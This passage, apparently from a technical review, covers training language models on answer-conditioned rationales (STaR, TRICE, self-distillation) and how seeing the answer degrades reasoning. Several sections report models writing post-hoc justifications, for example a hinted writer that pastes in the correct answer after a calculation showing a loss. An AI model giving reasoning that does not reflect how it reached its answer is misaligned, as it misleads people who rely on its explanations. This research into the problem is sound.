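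Writing reasoning from a known answer has spread well beyond STaR. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) call it reverse chain-of-thought generation in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*. The small language model described in *Nanbeige4.1-3B* (2026) was trained partly on reasoning that another model had reconstructed from polished answers. Peng and colleagues, some of whom work at the lab behind that model, measure and warn of a mismatch between reasoning written with the answer in view and the task of the model trained on it, which must reason without the answer. That model may pick up a confident, direct style that fails when it doesn't have the answer.

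Hints also help with a weakness of outcome rewards. If all 16 attempts at a hard problem fail, they get the same score, so there is no better attempt to reinforce. In *ExPO*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) address this by training the model on explanations it writes after seeing the correct answer. They argue that a good training example should be fairly likely under the current model and should make the correct answer more probable than the model's own failed reasoning does. On the hardest level of a standard maths benchmark, this worked better than training on expert solutions. The second requirement favours rationales that affect the answer, but a rationale that merely announced the answer would also meet it.

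*Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (Khanna, Nandan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the security company CrowdStrike that uses the method for a two-way choice, where guessing is easiest. The researchers trained a model to classify security alerts as malicious or benign, using nearly 390,000 real alerts that people had labelled. At first, when they gave the model the correct label and asked for an explanation, it often wrote things like "the answer is provided, and thus the correct answer is malicious". They then wrote more detailed instructions and used a second model to keep only explanations that read like independent analysis.

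Over 25 rounds of self-training, accuracy on alerts outside the training set rose from 72.0% to 81.7%, after an initial dip. This gain reflects hinted and unhinted rationales together, so it doesn't show how much the hints helped. The second model also judged only how the explanations read, and a justification can read like independent analysis when it isn't. *See, Think, Learn* (2025), which adapts STaR to questions about images, similarly argues that a model that has seen the answer may write a rationale that looks correct but contains flawed reasoning.

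*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) uses rationales as temporary help to turn some of the model's failed attempts into useful training signals. Unlike STaR, it does not train the model directly on the text of the rationales.

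## When learning from the answer is sound inference

STaR uses the correct answer to filter rationales the model wrote unaided, and also gives the model the answer as a hint. Filtering unaided attempts by their answers is ordinary statistical inference, although both uses can look like cheating because they make the training text depend on an answer the model won't have for a new question. Giving the hint is equally sound only if the model then writes the same mix of rationales that filtering would have left, and nothing guarantees that it will.

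### The rationale as a hidden variable

Suppose an examiner can see that a student got a question right but can't see the working. Students who do the calculation get the right answer more often than students who guess, so seeing the right answer should make the examiner more confident that this student did the calculation.

*Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* applies the same reasoning to language models, with the rationale r as the hidden variable between the question x and the correct answer y. Before anyone takes the answer into account, a rationale has probability p(r | x), called the prior. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior over rationales, which is the probability of each rationale given both the question and the correct answer:

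p(r | x, y) = p(r | x) · p(y | x, r) / p(y | x).

A rationale is more probable under the posterior than under the prior if it leads to the correct answer more often than the model's rationales do on average.

The posterior also determines how to train the model. The aim is to raise log p(y | x), the log-probability of the correct answer, allowing for every rationale the model could write. Write ∇ for the gradient, the direction in which to move the weights to raise a quantity fastest. The derivation takes three steps:

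1. The derivative of a logarithm is the derivative of the quantity divided by the quantity itself, so ∇ log p(y | x) = Σ ∇p(r, y | x) / p(y | x), where the sum runs over all rationales.
2. By the same rule, ∇p(r, y | x) = p(r, y | x) · ∇ log p(r, y | x).
3. The ratio p(r, y | x) / p(y | x) is the posterior, so ∇ log p(y | x) = Σ p(r | x, y) · ∇ log p(r, y | x).

The paper adds the assumption that a fixed rule reads the answer off the end of the rationale, as when the text closes with "The answer is (a)". The weights then affect the answer only through the rationale, and the result becomes

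∇ log p(y | x) = Σ p(r | x, y) · ∇ log p(r | x).

To make the correct answer more likely, one should draw rationales from the posterior and train the model to write them from the question alone. As in STaR, the answer only helps to choose the training text. Conditioning on the answer is therefore not a fault in itself.

The simplest way to draw from the posterior is rejection sampling, which here means generating rationales without a hint and keeping those that reach the correct answer. A rationale r is generated with probability p(r | x) and kept with probability p(y | x, r), so the kept rationales follow the posterior exactly.

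A model that can see the answer draws rationales not from the posterior but from another distribution, q(r | x, y), which depends on how the network responds to a prompt containing the answer. The two are easy to confuse because both are distributions over rationales given a question and an answer. *RAVR* (2025), which proposes a training method guided by reference answers, argues that conditioning on the answer makes above-average reasoning more probable. This follows from Bayes' rule for the posterior, but whether it holds for a model with the answer in its prompt has to be tested empirically.

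### Derivations and assertions

An invented example shows how much the difference can matter. Of the rationales a model writes, 10% are derivations, which work out the answer and reach the correct one 90% of the time. The other 90% are generic assertions, such as "this option makes the most sense", which reach the correct answer 20% of the time.

Out of 1,000 unhinted attempts, 90 derivations and 180 assertions reach the correct answer and pass the filter. Derivations are now 90 of 270 rationales, or 33%. If training makes the model write the two kinds in these new proportions, and the chance that each kind reaches the correct answer stays fixed, further rounds give:

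| | Share of derivations | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| After one round | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| After two rounds | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| After three rounds | 0.91 | 0.84 |

In the first round, twice as many assertions as derivations pass the filter, but training on this mix still helps because each round multiplies the ratio of derivations to assertions by 0.90/0.20, or 4.5. Lucky guesses slow the improvement but don't reverse it.

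Statisticians call this alternation between sampling the hidden variable and refitting the model expectation-maximisation. *An Expectation-Maximization Perspective on Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes reward-based training of reasoning in the same terms, and proves that no round of its idealised procedure makes the objective worse.

If the model is given the answer, it might write the same mix of rationales as before but always end on the correct answer. Out of 1,000 attempts, 100 derivations and 900 assertions would then pass the filter, so the share of derivations would stay at 10% however many rounds followed. The filter would remove nothing, because with the hint the final answer no longer depends on the kind of rationale. The hint would help if it led the model to write more derivations, as it did with STaR's sums. If it led the model to write only 5% derivations,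 training on them would lower the share of correct answers on new questions from 27% to 23.5%.

Holding the answer probabilities fixed simplifies the arithmetic, but real fine-tuning changes them because the model also learns the answers. This could weaken the filter over time, since a model that has memorized the answers to its training questions will answer them correctly whatever rationale it writes first.

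The filter can separate good rationales from bad ones only if the answer depends on the rationale. If derivations and assertions led to the correct answer equally often, the posterior would equal the prior. The model answers from only the question and the rationale, so for a given question, any difference in p(y | x, r) between two rationales is caused by their text. Sampling from the posterior therefore selects for rationales that cause correct answers, and post-hoc justifications do not cause them.

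That is a weaker property than good reasoning, since even a rationale that merely announces the correct answer has it. A flawed rationale can also be a legitimate draw from the posterior if its mistakes cancel. In one of the training paper's examples, Bobbie's last name would be twice as long as Jamie Grey's if it lost two letters, and Samantha's is three letters shorter than Bobbie's. The model counted five letters in "Grey" instead of four, doubled that to 10, and did not add back the two letters. It then subtracted three and got seven letters for Samantha's name, which is the correct answer.

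### How TRICE samples from the posterior

Rejection sampling is expensive when questions are hard. If the model solves a question once in 50 attempts, each usable rationale costs about 50 attempts. The method in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, called TRICE, spreads this work over the whole of training by remembering old successes:

1. The model writes a first rationale for every question, and the program stores it.
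2. At each training step, the model writes a new rationale for each question in a small batch, without a hint.
3. If the new rationale reaches the correct answer, it replaces the stored one. Otherwise the old one stays.
4. The program trains the model on the stored rationales that reach the correct answer and skips any question that has none.

This is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that approximate a difficult distribution through a series of random updates. For a question that the model solves once in 20 attempts, the stored rationale changes about once in 20 visits. Between changes, the rationale may come from an outdated version of the model, which biases training slightly. The bias shrinks as the model gets more accurate and changes more slowly.

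TRICE can also learn from wrong attempts. The gradient of log p(r | x) averages to zero over everything the model writes without a hint, so subtracting a multiple of the new attempt's gradient leaves the expected update unchanged but can make the update much less noisy. When the model is right about 90% of the time, a correct new rationale gets a weight of only about 0.1. After a wrong attempt, training strengthens the stored rationale with weight 1 and weakens the wrong one with weight about 0.9.

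On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 difficult, mostly multiple-choice tasks, the model saw the answer as a hint only when it wrote its first rationales. On the other benchmark, GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, starting from hinted rationales led to slower training and worse results, so the researchers used unhinted rationales throughout.

### A hinted writer that pasted in the answer

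The researchers also tried to train a hinted writer to match the posterior, using an existing technique called reweighted wake-sleep. The hinted writer proposes several rationales for each question. Each correct proposal gets a weight proportional to p(r | x) / q(r | x, y), and both the model and the hinted writer train on the weighted proposals. In theory, dividing by q corrects for how often the hinted writer proposes each rationale.

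In practice, the rationales sometimes shrank until they were empty. The weight is a product of one factor per token, and where the hinted and unhinted models disagree, most factors are slightly below one. Longer rationales therefore tended to get smaller weights, so training favoured shorter and shorter ones.

Careful tuning sometimes prevented this, but then the hinted writer gave the supplied answer without deriving it. In one GSM8K problem, Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which increase its value by 150%. The correct profit is $70,000. The hinted writer misread the increase, valued the house at $120,000, and calculated a loss of $10,000, but answered 70,000. The unhinted model had written nearly the same reasoning and answered −10,000.

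The researchers measured the difference between the hinted and unhinted writers with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(q/p) over text drawn from q, where q is the hinted writer's distribution and p is the unhinted writer's. It is measured in nats and is zero when the two distributions are identical. In one run, the writers differed by about 0.61 nats over all the reasoning before the answer section. Within the answer section they differed by about 42.5 nats, so the hinted writer typically gave its text about 3 × 10¹⁸ times the probability that the unhinted writer did. The researchers concluded that the hinted writer was copying the answer and had not learned to reason backwards.

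This closely resembles the hinted writer in the example above, whose reasoning stayed the same while its final answer became correct. The result shows that explicitly training a hinted writer to match the posterior may not prevent this behavior. The measurement comes from a single run of one training technique, so hinted writers may not always behave this way.

### What the comparisons found

The main experiments used a medium-sized version of Google's PaLM 2. The training method was prompt tuning, which adjusts a set of numbers placed in front of the prompt and takes fewer computing resources than changing the model's weights. Each BIG-Bench Hard task had only about 150 training questions, while GSM8K had 7,473. The table shows accuracy on new questions when the model always picks its most probable next token.

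| | BIG-Bench Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Training on answers alone | 70.4% | 19.4% |
| Training on human-written rationales | – | 58.6% |
| STaR | 62.0% | 53.5% |
| Rejection sampling | 64.6% | 77.9% |
| TRICE, correct rationales only | 67.8% | 72.8% |
| TRICE, also using wrong attempts | 72.8% | 74.7% |

TRICE scored highest on BIG-Bench Hard, but rejection sampling scored highest on GSM8K, by about three points. The paper's discussion nevertheless lists rejection sampling among the methods that TRICE outperforms. The GSM8K result doesn't count against the hidden-variable view, because rejection sampling is the more direct way to draw from the posterior. Both methods beat STaR on both benchmarks, and rejection sampling beat it by more than 20 points on GSM8K.

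This gap can't be attributed entirely to STaR's hints. STaR also generates its rationales by always choosing the most probable token, which reduces their variety, and it trains for many steps on the same set. By the end of training, the model had learned to reproduce its training rationales almost word for word on 19 of the 27 BIG-Bench Hard tasks. The researchers also scored only final answers and did not formally assess the reasoning.

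Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, ran a much cleaner test of hints. Qwen3-8B wrote two sets of rationales for the same 935 maths problems. The prompts for one set included only the problem, while those for the other also included the answer and a request for reasoning that arrives at it. The researchers kept only the rationales with correct answers in both sets, then trained a separate copy of the model on each set.

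The unhinted set is roughly a sample from the posterior. Training on it left accuracy on a standard maths benchmark at 95.1%, against 95.2% for the original model. This makes sense, since a model that is nearly always right has a posterior close to its prior. Training on the hinted set lowered accuracy to 78.9%. On harder competition problems, the model trained on the unhinted set scored 71.7%, and the one trained on the hinted set scored 44.4%. Shortening the unhinted rationales to match the hinted ones barely changed the unhinted model's accuracy, so length doesn't explain the gap.

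Most of the loss in accuracy came from the instruction to argue towards the answer. When the model saw the answer but had to derive it before stating it, accuracy recovered to 90.7%. Two more neutral instructions brought it to 93.7% and 94.3%. Seeing the answer thus lowered accuracy by about one point, and being asked to argue towards it lowered it by about 15. A hinted writer can apparently come close to the posterior if its prompt doesn't ask for a justification.

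Lee and colleagues found no such penalty on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science, which they attribute to these tests needing little derivation. The hidden-variable view gives a similar explanation. If the answer hardly depends on the rationale, it matters little which rationales the model trains on.

### Why hard questions drop out

STaR's basic version, without hints, also pursues a slightly different goal from TRICE. Zelikman and colleagues describe it as an approximate way to maximise the expected number of correct answers, which means raising p(y | x) where TRICE raises its logarithm. The two gradients are closely related:

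∇p(y | x) = p(y | x) · ∇ log p(y | x).

The extra factor p(y | x) is the model's current chance of answering correctly. A question it solves half the time therefore has 50 times the weight of one it solves 1% of the time, and a question it never solves has no weight. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* argues that this leads the model to "give up" on hard questions. In its experiments, even with hints, STaR had no correct rationale for 8.4% of the training questions in BIG-Bench Hard and 19.8% of those in GSM8K, compared with 1.2% on both for TRICE.

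Outcome rewards raise the same issue. For GRPO, the method behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, calculate that dividing by the standard deviation of the scores changes the factor p to √(p/(1 − p)). The resulting weights on ∇ log p(y | x) are:

| Model's chance of success | 1% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximising log-probability | 1 | 1 | 1 |
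| Maximising expected correct answers | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| GRPO | 0.10 | 1 | 3 |

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a one-line code change as a remedy. Ordinary outcome-reward training adds up the gradients of the successful attempts at a question and divides by the total number of attempts. The new method divides by the number of successes instead. If one attempt in 16 succeeds, its gradient gets a weight of 1 instead of 1/16. As the number of attempts grows, the update approaches the gradient of log p(y | x), by the same identity that TRICE uses.

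The researchers compared this method with GRPO on two Qwen3 models, using about 50,000 maths problems. It matched or beat GRPO on all four main benchmarks. The trained models also kept more of their variety. When allowed many attempts at a problem, they usually solved more problems than the original models did, whereas models trained with GRPO often solved fewer.

Whether the logarithm is the right target is open to dispute. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, prove that sampling until correct answers appear gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of log p, but they see no reason to prefer log p to p. Answering every question correctly maximizes any increasing function of p, and a flexible enough model would reach that solution whichever function it was trained on. They concede that the choice may affect the course of training.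 The later experiments suggest that it matters quite a lot in practice, where training stops well before the model gets every answer right.

Changing the weights can't help if neither the model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer, as Davis and Recht stress. Bayes' rule can only reweight rationales that the model already has some chance of writing, and TRICE ran into this limit on a multistep arithmetic task from BIG-Bench Hard. It reached 2% when it started from rationales the model had written itself and 59% when it started from three human-written examples.

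### Correcting the hinted writer

This limit is the best argument for hints, and later researchers have looked for ways to use them without abandoning the posterior. For any hinted writer q,

log p(y | x) = E[log p(y | x, r)] − KL(q ‖ prior) + KL(q ‖ posterior),

where E is an average over rationales from q, and KL is the divergence measured above. The first term is high when the rationales lead to the correct answer, and the second is a penalty for text that the model would be unlikely to write unhinted. Since the last term is never negative, the first two together are a lower bound on log p(y | x). The last term is the gap, and it vanishes only when the hinted writer matches the posterior.

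Training usually tries to close this gap using the hinted writer's own samples. Zhou and colleagues warn that a hinted writer trained this way may leak the answer into its reasoning. They instead train it on rationales that the ordinary model wrote without a hint, giving more weight to those that tend to lead to correct answers, so that it learns from examples of the posterior.

They then correct what it writes, using a weight with two factors. The first compares the rationale's probability without and with the hint, averaged per token to avoid the bias against long rationales that troubled TRICE's researchers. The second is the share of correct answers when the ordinary model reads the rationale without the hint and answers several times. This directly tests whether the rationale leads to the answer. The rationale in which Josh loses $10,000 would probably get a weight near zero, because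 a model that read the calculation without the hint would answer −10,000.

With these corrections, the hint helped. Starting from Qwen3-4B-Base, the full method averaged 55.7% on five maths benchmarks, compared with 48.2% for a version whose writer did not see the answer. But the models were first trained on about 17,000 solutions by stronger models, and the final training data also included those solutions. The result is therefore weaker evidence about models that learn only from their own reasoning.

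For reasoning tasks, Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, train a model to write rationales from the question alone, without the answer as a hint. The model learns to write each rationale with a probability proportional to p(r, y | x), so the answer affects only the training signal. They tested it on addition and subtraction, using a calculator that could handle only two numbers at a time. Training used 50 worked examples and 1,000 questions with answers.

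| | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers (longer than in training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on worked solutions | 72.1% | 19.6% | 12.8% |
| Reward maximisation | 30.6% | 13.7% | 5.6% |
| Sampling from the posterior | 95.2% | 75.4% | 40.7% |

Reward maximisation produced rationales that scored highly but did not even use the calculator correctly. The reward was the probability the original model assigned to a rationale and answer, and Hu and colleagues attribute the poor result partly to that model's inability to distinguish good rationales from bad ones. They attribute the better result to matching the whole posterior, which preserves a variety of rationales, whereas maximisation tends to converge on a few.

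## What a student learns from a teacher that has seen the answer

Lee and colleagues found that a model trained on rationales it had written to justify known answers did much worse on new maths problems, even though every rationale ended correctly. The model had picked up something harmful from training, but the scores don't show what. It could have learned false premises, a habit of skipping steps, or just a tone that never expresses doubt.

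The teacher is the model that sees the answer, and the student is the model that must later work without it. Often both are copies of the same network. Researchers have studied two main designs. In the first, the teacher writes whole rationales and the student imitates them, as with the hints in STaR. In the second, the student writes its own rationale and the teacher only scores it.

### Three measures of dependence on the answer

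Peng and colleagues measure anchoring, a rationale's dependence on the answer its writer could see. The answers in their study are mostly full replies to chat questions, so a rationale can borrow their wording as well as their conclusions.

Lexical anchoring measures this borrowing. It considers only the content words of the answer that don't already appear in the question:

lexical anchoring = Σ idf(w) · min(n_r(w), n_y(w)) / Σ idf(w) · n_y(w).

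Here n_r(w) and n_y(w) are the number of times the word w occurs in the rationale and in the answer, and idf(w) gives rarer words more weight. The score is 1 if the rationale repeats every such word at least as often as the answer uses it.

Trajectory anchoring measures how much the answer influences the writing along the way. It uses entropy, which is high when many next tokens are plausible and zero when only one is. Let s be the part of the rationale already written, and let H be the entropy of the model's probabilities for the next token. Then

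trajectory anchoring = (1/T) Σ [H(x, s) − H(x, y, s)],

where the sum runs over the T tokens of the rationale. Suppose that two next tokens are equally likely when the model sees only the question, but one of them becomes certain when it also sees the answer. The entropy falls from one bit to zero, so that position adds one bit to the sum.

Probabilistic anchoring measures how much the finished rationale reveals about the answer:

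probabilistic anchoring = [ℓ(y | x, r) − ℓ(y | x)] / −ℓ(y | x),

where ℓ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. Values below 0 count as 0. If the average is −2 without the rationale and −0.5 with it, the score is 0.75. A sound derivation should also make its answer easier to predict, so a high score is suspicious only when it is much higher than ordinary reasoning would produce.

### Telling the teacher to hide the answer

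An obvious remedy is to instruct the teacher not to reveal the answer until the end. Peng and colleagues tested this instruction and a harsher version that included threats. They scaled each measure between two extremes: reasoning written without the answer, and the answer itself pasted in as reasoning. Lower scores mean less dependence on the answer.

| Instruction to the teacher | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
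|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Do not reveal the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| The same, with threats | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Write a skeleton first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Hiding the answer slightly reduced the teacher's word overlap with it but raised trajectory anchoring, the answer's influence on what the teacher wrote next, by about 11%. Probabilistic anchoring fell a little.

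Peng and colleagues compare this to the psychologist Daniel Wegner's finding that people told not to think of a white bear think of it more. They argue that the model has to keep checking its text against the answer to avoid it. This is plausible, but we can't tell from entropy whether the model does this. Text that avoids a particular word is also easier to predict for a reader who knows the word, which could raise the score by itself.

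Their own remedy has the teacher first write a skeleton to follow, a list of steps with labels such as "planning", "inference", "evaluation" and "backtrack". Each step has a short description that leaves out the values, such as "calculate the ratio" instead of "calculate 0.5". The teacher then expands the skeleton into a full rationale. Although the teacher can see the answer throughout, all three scores fall by more than a fifth.

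Teachers sometimes omitted the labels or leaked results into the skeleton. A stronger version of the method therefore fine-tunes the teacher to write skeletons properly, then trains the student on that teacher's skeletons and rationales. Peng and colleagues report gains of up to 10 points over the instructions to hide the answer. On ArenaHard, a set of difficult chat requests, the student Qwen3-8B scored 50.8 after training on neutral rationales, 52.8 on those written under threat, and 59.5 with the stronger skeleton method. On a test of longer conversations, the instructions to hide the answer lowered the student's score from 38.2 to 35.5, or to 33.0 with the threats.

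The stronger method also fine-tunes the teacher, so weaker anchoring may not explain the whole gain. The simpler skeleton method, which changes only the prompt, gained about half as much on ArenaHard. In a smaller comparison, the skeleton method scored 48.2. Rationales that the teacher wrote without seeing the answer, with the best of three kept, scored 46.7, and the neutral answer-conditioned rationales scored 44.0.

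None of these methods kept the students from getting worse at maths. Qwen3-8B scored 70.0% on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME25), a contest for strong secondary-school students, before training. It scored 33.3% after training on neutral rationales and 44.2% after training with the stronger skeleton method. Part of the drop is probably because the training questions contained little maths of this difficulty. Peng and colleagues attribute much of the rest to the confident, direct style that the student learns from answer-conditioned rationales.

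### Fewer second thoughts

That style is easy to see in a study of pure maths problems. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model 100 problems that it usually failed. They counted uses of ten words that often express doubt, including "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and "check".

| What the model could see | Correct | Average length (tokens) | Words of doubt per response |
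|---|---|---|---|
| Only the problem | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| A solution without its thinking section | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| A full solution, including the thinking | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

The responses written with a full solution were much shorter, so they would have contained fewer such words anyway. But the rate also fell, from about 14 to 5 per thousand tokens. When the model saw only the final write-up, without the thinking that led to it, its style hardly changed.

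Kim and colleagues then trained one copy of the model on 800 correct responses written without access to a solution, and another on 800 correct responses written with access to a full one. On AIME24, the 2024 edition of the contest, the original model scored 54.8%, the first copy 51.0% and the second 20.2%. On an easier maths benchmark, the original scored 92.2%, the first copy 90.9% and the second 65.5%.

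Both sets of responses reached correct answers, but those written with access to a solution were about six times shorter, so the student could have learned brevity as well as overconfidence. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), by largely the same team, reports an experiment on expressions of doubt alone. The researchers trained four models on 800 of the models' own responses, generated while expressions of uncertainty were suppressed. All four models then scored lower on AIME24. The strongest fell from 50.0% to 30.0%, and one of the others fell from 16.7% to 3.3%. The exam has only 30 questions, so the second drop is from five correct answers to one. Still, the decline across all four models suggests that losing expressions of doubt is harmful even when the teacher has not seen the answer.

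### One update of on-policy self-distillation

Imitation also has a more general weakness. The student practises continuing the teacher's text, but in use it has to continue its own, mistakes included. On-policy self-distillation avoids this by having the student write the text that it trains on. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, introduced the standard version for maths. One update works as follows:

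1. The student sees the problem and writes an attempt of up to 1,024 tokens.
2. The teacher, a copy of the student with its original weights, sees the problem, a reference solution, and an instruction to solve the problem in its own way.
3. The teacher doesn't write anything. It reads the student's attempt and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token that could come next.
4. The program compares these probabilities with the student's own at the same position, and averages the differences over the attempt.
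5. Training changes the student's weights to reduce the average difference. The teacher's weights stay fixed.

Suppose that at some position the student gives "so" a probability of 0.50 and "wait" 0.20, while the teacher gives them 0.70 and 0.02. The update makes the student more likely to write "so" there and less likely to write "wait".

Unlike an outcome reward, this method corrects the student at every token. It never checks the student's final answer, and the student learns from failed attempts as well as successful ones. The method also takes little compute. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on maths for 50 updates in 0.66 GPU-hours, while 50 updates with GRPO, an outcome-reward method, took 114 GPU-hours.

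### Why the signal works against "wait"

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Self-Distillation for Reasoning RL via Pointwise Mutual Information*, work out exactly what the teacher rewards. Write p_S(v) and p_T(v) for the student's and the teacher's probabilities of a token v, and define

u(v) = log p_T(v) − log p_S(v).

They measure the difference between student and teacher with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, averaged over the student's tokens:

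1. The divergence is D = Σ p_S(v) · log[p_S(v) / p_T(v)], which equals −Σ p_S(v) · u(v).
2. With the teacher held fixed, the gradient is ∇D = −Σ u(v) · ∇p_S(v) + Σ ∇p_S(v). The second sum is zero because the student's probabilities always add up to one.
3. Since ∇p_S(v) = p_S(v) · ∇log p_S(v), the direction that reduces D is Σ p_S(v) · u(v) · ∇log p_S(v).

This is the policy gradient, with u(v) as the reward for writing token v. Training therefore strengthens a token if the teacher assigns it a higher probability than the student does, and weakens it if the teacher assigns it a lower one.

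The teacher and student are the same network, so the only difference between them is that the teacher's prompt contains the solution, c. If s is again the text so far, then

u(v) = log[p(v | x, c, s) / p(v | x, s)].

This is the pointwise mutual information between the token and the solution, which measures how much knowing one changes the probability of the other. In the example above, "wait" gets log(0.02/0.20), or about −2.3, and "so" gets about +0.3. The equality is exact only while the teacher and student have the same weights. Zhao and colleagues also average the divergence over the teacher's tokens instead of the student's, which changes the size of the corrections, but each one still moves the student's probability towards the teacher's.

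In principle, this could be an excellent reward. If the solution c were just the correct answer y, and the teacher updated its probabilities by Bayes' rule, then u(v) would equal log p(y | x, s, v) − log p(y | x, s), the amount by which writing the token v raises the log probability of the correct answer. "Wait" would lose probability only where writing it made a correct answer less likely.

A real teacher doesn't follow Bayes' rule, and a model with a solution in its prompt seldom reconsiders. When Shen and colleagues scored attempts at AIME25 problems, the strongly rewarded tokens included "Given", "Assign" and "holds", while the strongly penalised ones included "Wait", "Maybe" and "Alternatively".

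A teacher that has seen the solution can discourage the self-correction that might have rescued a student's attempt. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) gives one hand-picked example, from an attempt that ended in a wrong answer. The student had written "But wait", and the teacher with the solution scored these two tokens −1.96 and −4.97, so it gave "wait" about 1/140 of the student's probability. Without the solution, the same teacher favoured this kind of self-correction.

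Forks are positions where the teacher's most likely token has a probability below 0.25. For a thinking model, which reasons at length before answering, the typical share of positions that were forks fell from 8.3% to 3.5% once the teacher saw the full solution. For a model that answers more directly, the share stayed near 6%.

Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that these measurements don't prove that losing "wait" lowers accuracy. Kim and colleagues tested this more directly by adding a penalty for their ten words of doubt to ordinary outcome-reward training, without a teacher that had seen the solution. The model's responses became shorter and its accuracy fell, though by less than under self-distillation. The words seem to help the model reach correct answers, or at least to mark where it does the reasoning that helps.

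Shen and colleagues reversed the signal, so that training moved the student away from the teacher's preferences, while an outcome reward still favoured correct answers. For Qwen3-8B, the average score on five maths benchmarks was 57.4% with the outcome reward alone, 30.6% with ordinary self-distillation and 65.7% with the reversed signal. The reversed signal also gave the highest scores in the other four models they tested. They picked the best checkpoint of each run using the same benchmarks, which inflates all the scores, but the gap between the ordinary and reversed signals is too large for this to explain.

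### Gains in some models, losses in others

Zhao and colleagues originally reported that Qwen3-1.7B rose from 36.7% to 43.9% on AIME25 after 50 updates, then slipped to 41.1% after 100. Larger models gained less. Averaged over three contests, Qwen3-4B gained only 0.2 points after 100 updates, and Qwen3-8B gained 1.6.

In their review of the method, *One Symptom, Three Levers*, Robert and Qader (2026) explain why such numbers need care. One question on a 30-question exam is worth 3.3 points, and single runs of the same model can differ by as much as 15 points. The reported scores average 12 attempts per question, which reduces the noise from random sampling but not from having so few questions. Scores from the best checkpoint also overstate typical performance. Qwen models sometimes improve even when the training signal is random, so a result from this family alone is weak evidence that the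 method works.

Kaur and colleagues found that scores fell for all five thinking models they trained. Qwen3-1.7B's average score on AIME24, AIME25 and a third contest fell from 37.2% to 30.8%, a relative drop of 17%. Qwen3-8B's average fell from 63.5% to 57.8%. The smallest drop was in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, from 61.2% to 60.4%.

The conflict with the earlier gains may come from whether the student used long thinking in its training attempts. Qwen3 models have a long thinking mode that can be switched on or off. Zhao and colleagues had it off while the student wrote its training attempts and on during the final test. When Kaur and colleagues switched it off during training, Qwen3-4B kept its original average of 59%, but with it on, the average fell to 53%. The teacher's signal seems to do the most damage when it is applied directly to the long deliberation that the student will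 later need.

A cleaner test of what seeing the solution does used Qwen3-1.7B as the student and the larger Qwen3-8B as the teacher. The student averaged 37.2% before training, 39.2% after training with a teacher that saw only the problem, and 35.0% after training with the same teacher shown a full solution. The student's use of "wait" barely changed in the first case, but fell from 3.85 to 2.54 per thousand tokens in the second.

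When the model taught itself, the changes in wording were smaller. Relative to length, verification words such as "check" became 17% rarer and backtracking words such as "wait" about 2% rarer. Most of the drop in such words came from the responses being shorter. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens per response, the trained models did as well as the originals or better. They fell behind at 32,000 tokens and above, where the originals could use the extra tokens to keep searching for an answer.

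With a solution in its prompt, the teacher writes short responses that are usually right. The student learns to write short responses too, but without the solution that made the teacher's responses reliable.

A confident style can still suit narrow tasks. Kim and colleagues note that self-distillation does well on a chemistry dataset with only six main types of problem. When they trained Qwen3-8B on 128 or fewer maths problems, self-distillation quickly reached high training scores with responses up to eight times shorter, but at 512 problems it fell behind training with outcome rewards. Even with the full training set of about 14,000 problems, self-distillation left the model below its original level on new contest problems.

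They also found that updating the teacher makes the shift worse. A teacher that slowly follows the student's weights becomes more confident as the student does, and then pushes the student further in the same direction. Even when the teacher moved only 5% of the way towards the student at each update, responses shortened more and accuracy fell further than with a fixed teacher.

### More reliable on one try, less varied over sixteen

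Average accuracy can hide another change, a loss of diversity in the student's outputs. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) studies a variant in which the teacher sees one of the student's own correct attempts instead of a reference solution. On science questions, the trained models did well on a single try, but further tries added little.

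Robert and Qader report that Qwen3-8B's accuracy on one try rose from 71.9% to 73.4%, but the share of questions it got right at least once in 16 tries fell from 83.6% to 78.5%. The original study mainly compares self-distillation with outcome rewards, so the 83.6% figure may come from a model trained with outcome rewards rather than from the untrained model. In that case, self-distillation preserved less variety than outcome rewards did, but didn't necessarily reduce the variety the model started with.

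Nicolicioiu and colleagues explain the effect by deriving the policy that each kind of training would ideally reach. Let p₀(r | x) be the original model's probability of an attempt r. With an outcome reward R and a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model, the ideal policy is proportional to

p₀(r | x) · exp(R / β).

Two correct attempts have the same R, so their relative probabilities don't change. With self-distillation, the ideal policy is proportional to

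p₀(r | x) · exp(I(r) / (1 + β)),

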